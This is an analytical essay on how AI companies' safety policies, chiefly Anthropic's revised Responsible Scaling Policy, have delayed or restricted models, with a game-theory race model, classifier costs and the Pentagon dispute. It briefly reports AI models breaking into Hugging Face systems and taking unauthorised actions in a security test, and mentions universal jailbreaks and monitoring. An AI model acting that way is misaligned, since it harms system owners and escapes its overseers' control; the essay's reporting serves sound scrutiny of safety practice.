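A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls asking Anthropic employees about earlier assurances that the company would not push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, the commenter writes, the employees contrasted those vague assurances with the Responsible Scaling Policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold Anthropic to. If those conversations were typical, some people trusted the company because of a promise that it later withdrew for reasons it had partly foreseen.

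Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the new policy in the post under discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He acknowledges that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", but replies that Anthropic could always revise the RSP and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. It is true that Anthropic could always revise the RSP, but the warning he describes fits the footnote of October 2024 much better than the original policy, whose exception was for a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Readers who concluded from the 2023 text that ordinary competition would not excuse dropping the commitments had understood it correctly.

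A company can still be right to withdraw a promise that it should not have made. If Anthropic had come to believe that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, keeping the promise on paper would have misled everyone who relied on it. Announcing the change in advance at least let people object before a crisis. The old promise also gave Anthropic a strong reason not to find dangers, because finding one would have required it to pause. Under the new policy, Anthropic can admit that a model poses a high risk without automatically having to shut down part of its business, so it may be franker in its Risk Reports than it was in its old assessments.

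But the same flexibility makes it easier to continue after finding a danger. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told TIME that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which risk rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Fixed thresholds had at least created such moments, even if the tests for whether a model had crossed them were poor.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether the conditions in the new policy apply, including what counts as "clear evidence" about a competitor and a "strong argument" about its own models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how much discretion this gives the company. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for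 automated research. Anthropic had concluded otherwise, and did not announce that it had met the threshold until November. Self-judgement was a weakness of the old policy too, and outsiders can now examine more of the reasoning, but the old policy tied an unfavourable judgement to a definite consequence.

The loss of trust may be the hardest damage to repair. Under the policy, the board must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before approving changes to the RSP, but it does not need the Trust's consent. Anthropic could therefore rewrite Appendix A much as it rewrote the promise to pause. That weakens the appendix in particular, because its promise to match careful competitors can influence them only if they believe it.

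In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls halting AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, but says Anthropic would still stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Under the 2023 promise, Anthropic had to show that its safeguards were adequate before it could continue, whereas now it must stop only if it becomes convinced that safety is impossible. Its evidence on biological weapons has been so ambiguous that it could spend a long time unable to show that its safeguards are adequate, yet not convinced that safety is impossible.

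### OpenAI and Google DeepMind have exceptions too

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels. A model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard. As written, this commitment to halt is closer to Anthropic's old promise than anything in Anthropic's current policy.

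The same document allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

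That last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful company, but it does not stop a gradual decline in safeguards. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 40 when OpenAI had required 80. OpenAI could drop to 45 and still be more careful than the rival. If a third company copied the clause, it could justify 46 by pointing to the same rival. Each could correctly claim to have added little to the danger, because the first release had already created most of it. OpenAI applies its test of overall risk itself, so a great deal depends on how strictly it does so.

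Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" in a similar way. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a case that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable, and an internal governance body must approve it before general release. The third version, published in September 2025, extended this to some large internal uses of models that could accelerate AI research. The framework also recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they protect society much less if only one developer adopts them. Google DeepMind says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same.

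All three companies have reserved some right to take fewer precautions because of their rivals. Anthropic gave up an unconditional promise, OpenAI kept a rule to halt but added an exception, and Google DeepMind used conditional language but had never made as prominent a pledge. OpenAI's exception is the most specific because it applies only after a competitor has released a dangerous system, whereas Anthropic changed its whole policy in anticipation of a situation.

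### Does pausing alone make the world less safe?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) mathematically models this kind of competition, with teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It predates all three companies' frameworks, but it makes the collective-action argument precise enough to check.

Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*, so a winner with a safety level of 0.6 leaves a 40% chance of disaster.

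Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and every loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team with *e* = 0 is equally happy whoever builds safe AI, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose company A has a capability of 0.8, company B has 0.5, both know this, and *e* is 0.5. If A chooses safety of 0.8, its score is 0, and B can win by setting its own safety just below 0.5. B then has nearly a 50% chance of a good outcome worth 1. If B holds back instead, it has an 80% chance of an outcome worth only 0.5, or 0.4 on average, so B races.

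If A lowers its safety to 0.6, B has to go below 0.3 to win. Winning that way is worth at most 0.3 to B, which it can get by holding back, so B gains nothing from racing. If A were any more careful, B would gain by racing. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. With *e* at 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70%, although neither company's abilities have changed. Rivalry lowers safety because a follower that hates losing will accept more danger to win, and the leader has to lower its own safety to stay ahead.

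The example supports part of Anthropic's reasoning, because a binding promise by one company would have made everyone less safe. If A had promised to keep its safety at 0.8, B would have overtaken it with safety of just under 0.5, and the chance of disaster would have been about 50% instead of 40%.

If A instead pauses completely, B has nobody left to beat and can choose perfect safety. But if there is also a company C with a capability of 0.45, B leads by only 0.05, its safety falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster is 90%. A's pause has then turned a race with a comfortable leader into a close one, which is what Anthropic fears.

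But this depends on A having had a comfortable lead. If A's capability is 0.52, barely ahead of B's, its safety while racing is only 0.04, and the chance of disaster is 96%. Leaving would reduce that to 90%. When the leaders are very close, one more competitor adds almost no safety in this model, and Amodei himself describes a close race. His argument for staying in needs another assumption, such as that Anthropic is more careful than its rivals would be in the same position.

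The number of companies and what they know also affect the result. The table gives the average chance of disaster when *μ* is 1, calculated from the model's equations. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*). If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *c*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)).

| What companies know | Two companies, *e* = 0.5 | Three companies, *e* = 0.5 | Two companies, *e* = 1 | Three companies, *e* = 1 |
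|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| Only their own | 56% | 63% | 67% | 75% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 53% | 67% | 75% |

Adding a company makes every case in the table worse, because each company is less likely to win and the gap between the top two tends to shrink. When enmity is very low, a third company can sometimes help, because the best of three is likely to be more capable than the best of two and so can be more cautious.

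The outcome here is always safest when companies don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result. A company that knows it is behind has a clear reason to gamble. Revealing everyone's position can undo some of this harm when enmity is moderate, because a company with a clear lead learns that it doesn't need to cut corners. A larger *μ* also helps, since it means that differences in ability matter more than anything a company could gain by skimping on safety.

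The numbers are not a forecast, because the model leaves out a great deal, including governments. It describes a single race with one winner, while real companies release AI models every few months and can respond to each other's choices. In the model, safety only slows a team down, so a safeguard can't attract customers or spread to competitors through published research. The model also assumes that all teams care equally about avoiding disaster, which rules out the claim that Anthropic was founded on.

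A company also cannot promise to be careful on condition that its rivals are, although Appendix A tries to. Such a promise needs information about rivals' safeguards, and the model covers only information about their capabilities. A published Risk Report reveals some of both. A competitor that learns Anthropic's research is speeding up may hurry out of fear, but one that learns how Anthropic's filters work can try to match them. Amodei says he has seen matching happen on a small scale. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety or other good practices persuaded them to join. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. But losing a few job candidates puts much less pressure on a company than losing the race.

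## When have safety rules delayed or restricted a model?

Anthropic held back a model before it had a written safety policy. Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because the technology was so new that it wasn't sure how safe the model was. Anthropic had no paying users to lose at the time. Safety frameworks led to only some of the later delays and restrictions, which affected models that customers wanted.

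### Claude Opus 4 and ASL-3

Anthropic first used its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the biological-weapons threshold that it didn't need them. But it did somewhat better than older models on tasks related to weapons, so Anthropic started preparing ASL-3 for future models, partly to leave time to fix mistakes.

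Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Opus 4 did better than earlier models on tasks such as acquiring viruses, and that some outside testers said it performed differently in kind from any model they had tried. Kaplan told Perrigo, in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, that in trials the model helped novices significantly more than Google search or earlier models did. He said Anthropic couldn't rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, but he did not claim that it was.

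The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous ones in real time. Anthropic described forbidden, borderline and harmless uses, then generated artificial examples of each to train the classifiers. They initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also included chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. They are designed to detect long chains of questions more than requests for single facts, because making such a weapon takes many difficult steps, while a fact such as a chemical formula is easy to look up.

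Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, ways of wording requests that reliably get past all the protections. By the launch, its reward programme had found one, which the company patched after paying the finder $25,000.

ASL-3 also brought more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes a second (both invented numbers), copying them out would take nearly 28 hours, giving the security team time to notice. Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to attacks by states.

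Nothing suggests that the work on safeguards delayed Opus 4. "We really don't want to impact customers," Kaplan said earlier that month, while his colleagues were finishing the safeguards. A conditional rule is supposed to work this way, since the threat of a blocked launch gives a company a reason to start preparing early. But because the safeguards were ready, the launch did not test whether Anthropic would withhold a finished model that lacked them.

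Anthropic explained that its policy required the higher standard whenever the company had not yet determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold, and it had not determined this for Opus 4. Anthropic also called the step precautionary and said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring, which makes the step sound more voluntary than it was.

### A narrower rule eight days before launch

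Anthropic expanded the list of insiders that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against in version 2.2 of its RSP, which took effect on May 14, eight days before the release. The list had previously covered only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic extended it to all insiders whom a state had compromised, and to sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else.

The company called the revision minor. If its security already met the older wording, the change had no effect on Opus 4. If not, the change allowed a release that the older rule would have blocked. Outsiders can't tell which is true. Breaking the policy would have carried no penalty beyond a damaged reputation.

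A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, accuses the company of changing an earlier commitment before releasing Opus 4. One reader agreed that the commitment had changed but asked whether Anthropic had technically broken it, since the company was only treating Opus 4 as if it had reached ASL-3. The distinction matters for any promise that takes effect when a model actually crosses a threshold. A company that adopts safeguards "provisionally" does not have to act on such a promise as long as its tests remain inconclusive.

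### OpenAI's first "High" models

OpenAI reached the same point two months later. On July 17, 2025, it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer of its own. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had warned in June that it expected its coming models to reach this level, but said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent did. It took the same approach with the reasoning version of GPT-5 in August.

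To meet the Preparedness Framework's requirement for safeguards, OpenAI used a two-stage filter. A fast classifier picks out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model checks whether the answer would give dangerous help. OpenAI announced the product's classification under the framework on launch day, so here too the written rule changed what customers received but did not visibly delay the launch.

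### The zone of ambiguity

Both companies acted before they knew whether their models were dangerous. Anthropic later called this situation a "zone of ambiguity", in which tests can establish neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

A quick biology test measures knowledge, but making a weapon also takes practical skill at steps that often fail. A model that lacks the knowledge can't help much, so failing the test is good evidence that it is safe. Passing doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because harmless models also acquire this knowledge as they improve.

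Some invented numbers make this clearer. Suppose experts begin with a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that 98% of dangerous models would pass the test. When harmless models know little biology, perhaps 10% of them pass. A pass then raises the chance of danger to

0.30 × 0.98 ÷ (0.30 × 0.98 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 81%

Once 80% of harmless models know enough to pass, the same calculation gives a model that passes only a 34% chance of being dangerous, barely above the starting point. A fail would still lower the chance to about 4%, but new models rarely fail.

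| Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 1% |
| 80% | 34% | 4% |

A better test would have novices do the laboratory work, some with a model's help and some without. This would measure something much closer to the real danger, but the trial Anthropic supported was inconclusive. In a public reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says the company has seen concerning results in its trials and has blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. A blocked attempt suggests that someone wanted help, but it doesn't show whether the help would have worked.

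The 2025 rule sensibly limited Anthropic's discretion in ambiguous cases by requiring it to apply the safeguards whenever it couldn't rule out the danger. But people still had to decide how far below a threshold was far enough, how long to keep testing and whether the filters worked. Kaplan, a co-founder with a large stake in the company, was its Responsible Scaling Officer at the time. He had to make these judgements while competitors were releasing models and Anthropic was trying not to disrupt its customers.

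Commercial pressure can influence such decisions without anyone lying. A team with a launch date may stop looking for jailbreaks sooner, or give more weight to less worried experts. In May 2025 Anthropic chose the cautious option, which deserves some credit. That choice was also fairly easy, because the safeguards already existed and, in Anthropic's tests, increased the computing needed to run the model only moderately.

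The same difficulty has since arisen in AI research. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on judgements "more subjective than we would like". If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to identify the main dangers from a model pursuing its own aims and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly stronger than Opus 4.5. Anthropic therefore did much of the work that the threshold would have required without having to concede that the model had reached it.

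### Claude Mythos and hacking

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic revealed in April 2026, is the finished model it has restricted longest since adopting the RSP. The company considered the model too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected partners who worked on defending computer systems, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. The RSP had no capability threshold for hacking, so the company's leaders made this decision on their own judgement.

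On June 9, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to ordinary customers. According to Fortune (2026), it was more capable than any model Anthropic had previously made generally available. Fable 5 had safeguards against misuse, and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5, a version without them, from the public. Anthropic also quietly downgraded certain requests to Fable 5, but changed course within two days of the release because of criticism. Hidden restrictions are a poor precaution because customers can't tell whether the model has failed or the company has limited it, and researchers can't easily check whether the limit is sensible.

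The arrangement depended on the safeguards working. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* points out that if users could easily jailbreak Fable, they would gain an ability that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release. A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an order asking companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. The government then restricted Fable, adding a limit to the one Anthropic had thought sufficient.

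*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, from February, when the company first had models of this class, to June. "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead," he wrote. But any developer spends some time testing a model before selling it, so part of the four months would have passed anyway. The delay was about two months if counted from the April announcement.

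Amodei included Mythos in a list of nine decisions that, in his view, cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he believes that in several cases the company was forced to act by other legitimate considerations, including some that the public can't easily see. He does not single out Mythos, and that decision fits Anthropic's stated reason well, since a company that only wanted publicity could have announced the model's abilities and then sold it.

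Defenders' head start was useful but short. By October, Anthropic was saying that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software weaknesses. Restricting a model gives defenders time only until someone else releases a similar one. In this case, that took about eight months from the date Amodei gives for the first Mythos-class models.

### Pauses after the summer's break-ins

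OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026 after their models had attacked real systems. Several OpenAI models broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an internal test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks, and Anthropic's, which covered unreleased models, lasted several weeks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

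OpenAI's written rules may have contributed to the pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company adopted new safety practices after finding that its coming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. "Potentially critical" resembles the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but the phrase leaves open whether Astra had reached the level at which the company must halt. Altman also explained the decision more loosely, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if its models' abilities were outstripping its progress on safety. The pause was brief, and by October Mowshowitz was citing Astra's quality as one reason for Anthropic's weaker third quarter.

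The distinction between rules and judgement is clearer in Anthropic's case. In mid-August, it said that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. At the end of the month, it disclosed that it had paused some training anyway. The statements are consistent because a company can choose to pause when it doesn't think it has to.

Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing some new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. That requirement is stricter than a fixed return date, although Anthropic chose the criteria.

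Gizmodo reports that Anthropic suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and gave no date for resuming them. This precaution made another escape during testing less likely, but it also hurt safety because outsiders would learn less about those models before customers got them.

Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, called the pauses a good first step but wanted something more predictable than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". He also thought serious preventative controls were still missing. The companies have added some automatic controls. OpenAI's new monitoring system alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time. This rule is firmer than most in the safety frameworks because nobody has to weigh the pause against a launch date, but it applies to a model's current activity, not its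 sale.

### The training delay in the prospectus

Anthropic disclosed another delay to investors when it filed to go public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, to strengthen its defences against theft. Waiting until after training would have been less safe, because thieves can also steal a partly trained model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that the disclosure was already in the first version of the prospectus, dated October 26. People who bought shares in November therefore had warning that Anthropic might put security ahead of speed.

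On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that pre-training of the next frontier model would start in January instead of November. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay of at least six weeks is meant to improve security for the weights and alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. More than 100 technical employees moved from frontier development to safety work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision.

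These may be two accounts of the same delay. Both involve protection against theft, and in late October Anthropic could already have postponed training planned for November. But the prospectus gives theft as the only reason, and the stated lengths differ slightly ("more than a month" and "at least six weeks"). Counting them separately could credit Anthropic twice for one decision.

Amodei announced other restrictions in the same essay, and some news reports conflated them with the training delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because its misuse classifiers were not good enough. It had also limited its staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying the training delay could get longer if the company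 was not satisfied with its progress by January.

The release pause most closely matches what Anthropic promised in 2023, because the models existed, customers could have bought them and the safeguards weren't ready. But Amodei described the missing standard as one that "we believe more capable models require", which sounds more like a management decision than a threshold in the policy. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, rightly treats the pause itself as news.

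Limiting internal use may matter just as much, because Anthropic relies on Claude to speed up its research, and keeping a new model from its own staff slows work on the next one. The company is also testing a two-week wait before it uses a frontier model to train future models. It took these steps without waiting for its rivals, so they are a modest exception to Mowshowitz's earlier reading of the prospectus, which was that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

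### When the product came first

Companies have sometimes released models before publishing safety documents for them, or without publishing any. OpenAI launched deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, on February 2, 2025. It published the system card, which describes the safety tests and their results, on February 25. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published the first model card for it, a similar document, about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card.

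Each company had an explanation. Google had labelled its release experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Deep research went first to subscribers on OpenAI's most expensive plan, so fewer people used it during the gap. A late document doesn't prove that a company skipped the tests. But customers were using these models before outsiders could examine the case for their safety. And if a company can postpone the documents by calling a release "experimental", it can set its own deadline.

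Anthropic's known lapses from this period were small and involved its testing. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under the RSP and found that it had completed one round of testing three days late. It had also replaced some of the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy. Anthropic disclosed both lapses itself.

Two other findings were more serious. Some tests hadn't used basic techniques that improve a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or try a question several times and keep the best answer. Such tests can underestimate a model's abilities, and models judged less capable get weaker safeguards. In one area, Anthropic also hadn't designed its tests to provide the safety margin its policy required, which was meant to give warning well before a model became dangerous. The company judged the risk minimal in every case.

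Anthropic responded partly by tracking the gaps and partly by relaxing its rules, which moved them some of the way towards its practice. Testing every six months instead of every three probably did allow more careful work, and the company admitted that it could not yet predict safety margins with any confidence.

### What the episodes have in common

| Episode | Did a written rule require action? | Delay or restriction |
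|---|---|---|
| First Claude, 2022 | No, Anthropic had no policy yet | About six months |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, because Anthropic couldn't rule out the danger | New filters and security; no known delay |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Yes, once OpenAI treated it as High | New filters; no known delay |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | No, the RSP had no threshold for hacking | Partners only, for two to four months depending on the starting date |
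| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Possibly, if Astra was Critical | Two weeks |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | No | Several weeks |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | No | At least six weeks before training starts |

In these cases, no written threshold kept a finished model off the market for months. A defender of the frameworks can argue that the absence of long delays is a sign of success. Anthropic wanted its policy to force the company to have safeguards ready by launch day, and it had them ready for Opus 4.

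That defence works for biological-weapons filters, which a company can build in a few months and run at moderate expense. It is weaker for safeguards that would take years or need a government's help, because Anthropic removed its promise to wait for those safeguards, and the promise had not delayed a model by then. The change to ASL-3 security in May 2025 may have been a smaller example of this. On this evidence, written rules have worked when compliance was manageable, and companies have revised them when it looked likely to become too burdensome.

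The longer delays have come from companies' judgement rather than their rules, so companies can show restraint without a rule requiring it. But Anthropic restricted Mythos in a quarter when its revenue more than doubled, and Amodei announced the November delay just after the company raised a record sum from investors. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has yet had to choose between a long delay and paying its bills.

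## Does caution lose customers or win them?

Delaying a release loses a company a few months of sales, but everyday safeguards burden it for as long as it sells the model. It pays for the computing that runs its filters, and they block some harmless requests. Some customers also dislike the rules enough to buy elsewhere. By its own measurements, Anthropic has got its main weapons filters to use little computing and block few harmless requests. Lost customers are harder to count, but customer objections have already made Anthropic give up one safeguard.

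### What do the filters cost to run?

Anthropic's weapons filters are the classifiers it introduced with Claude Opus 4. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which was trained on examples generated from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifier for answers checked each one as Claude wrote it and could stop it partway through.

Running extra models on every request is expensive. The first version added 23.7% to the computing needed to answer users, even though the researchers built it from a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to save money. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a random sample of 5,000 with ordinary users.

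The latest version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives most requests only a quick check with a probe, a very small classifier that reads signals inside Claude instead of processing the text again. The probe sends anything suspicious to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic tried the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 1, 2025, recording what it would have refused without refusing anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the larger classifier, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

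Out of a million requests, the probe would clear 945,000 and send 55,000 to the second check, and the system would refuse about 500. If the probe decided alone, it would block all 55,000. The second check lets Anthropic make the probe oversensitive, so that it misses fewer dangerous requests, without annoying tens of thousands of customers.

The first version's 0.38 percentage points equals 3,800 per million, but the two rates aren't strictly comparable because the older one counts extra refusals across whole conversations, while the newer one counts all refusals of single requests. Some of the 500 refused requests were probably dangerous ones that the system was right to block, so the number of harmless requests refused is probably below 500.

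The new system's computing overhead is 3.5% of its predecessor's. If the predecessor added 23.7%, the new one adds about 0.8% (0.035 × 23.7%). Anthropic's bill for serving customers in the first half of 2026 was $2.4 billion. On that base, the old overhead would cost about $570 million and the new one about $20 million. These figures are only illustrative, since the bill already includes some filtering, but they show how quickly engineering can cut the cost of a safeguard.

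Anthropic's own researchers made these measurements, and the company benefits from showing that safety is cheap. But it also pays for the computing, so it has little reason to underestimate the cost.

### Whose requests do they refuse?

A filter that refuses an average of 500 requests in a million can affect some customers much more than others. If 1% of all requests concern biology and every refusal falls on one of those, the filter refuses 5% of biology requests. A vaccine laboratory might cancel its contract over that rate, even though a law firm would never notice the filter.

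In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and its suppliers to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and nothing in the court record suggests that the agency was unhappy with the result. Government lawyers still brought up the incident repeatedly when they fought Anthropic in court a year later.

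Anthropic can avoid some refusals by loosening its filters for customers it trusts. Claude Gov, its version for national security users, gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Looser filters help legitimate users, but safety then depends on Anthropic choosing the right customers.

### The 30-day data rule

Far more customers objected to a rule about their data. Many businesses buy AI under "zero data retention", meaning the supplier does not store their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it insisted on storing prompts and answers for at least 30 days. Anthropic told customers who wanted zero retention that they could keep using its older models. The rule also applied to customers who bought the new models through a cloud platform such as Microsoft's Azure.

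The rule was meant to help staff catch attackers who spread a job over many accounts and several days. A filter that sees one conversation at a time can miss them, but stored records let staff find the pattern later. Anthropic limited the intrusion by letting only a small group of approved reviewers read the data and recording each access in a tamper-proof log. It also deleted the data after 30 days unless its systems had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

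Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 anyway. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret puzzles, also declined, because running its verified tests would have exposed the questions. Anthropic acknowledged in its August Risk Report that the rule would be unpopular with customers who had come to expect zero retention.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement at the start of September, less than three months after the launch. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that the change followed OpenAI's adoption of zero retention and complaints from businesses. Anthropic's replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is supposed to eventually give customers the same privacy while still letting the company guard against misuse. Anthropic gave few technical details, so outsiders could not tell how much of its ability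 to spot attackers it would keep. The analyst firm Constellation Research judged in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price* that the big gains for customers were zero retention and lower prices, although Anthropic was promoting the models as advances in coding and office work.

The rule's effect on sales is hard to separate from that of Anthropic's other troubles that summer. Mowshowitz, who points investors to a discussion of the retention problem on page 49 of the prospectus, lists that problem among the reasons for slower growth in the third quarter. He also cites competition from Astra and three unpopular Opus models, and mentions claims that demand dips in summer. Anthropic clearly lost some sales of Fable 5 because of the rule, though some of those customers may have kept paying for older Claude models.

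### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's most expensive refusal involved the US military. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's military terms were already looser than its commercial ones. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

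In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that "lawful" was too weak a limit on surveillance, because AI allows new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

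Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep sabotaged technology out of military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflict, since the designation implies that Claude endangers national security and invoking the Act implies that it is essential.

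Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including non-military work.

That last order was a bigger commercial threat than losing the $200 million agreement, which was worth about as much as Anthropic earned every 26 hours in the third quarter of 2026. Many large companies sell something to the military, and Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency that regulates medicines.

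Officials did not act as if they thought Claude was dangerous. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the official whose memo had justified it emailed Anthropic that a deal was "very close". In April, after Anthropic revealed its Mythos model, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it. At least some agencies wanted the model enough to use it despite the dispute.

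### Why the courts disagreed

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, from a 2010 defence measure | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, whatever the motive |
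| Was Anthropic punished for its speech? | Yes | No, it was excluded for refusing a contract term |
| Result | Designation and contractor ban unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

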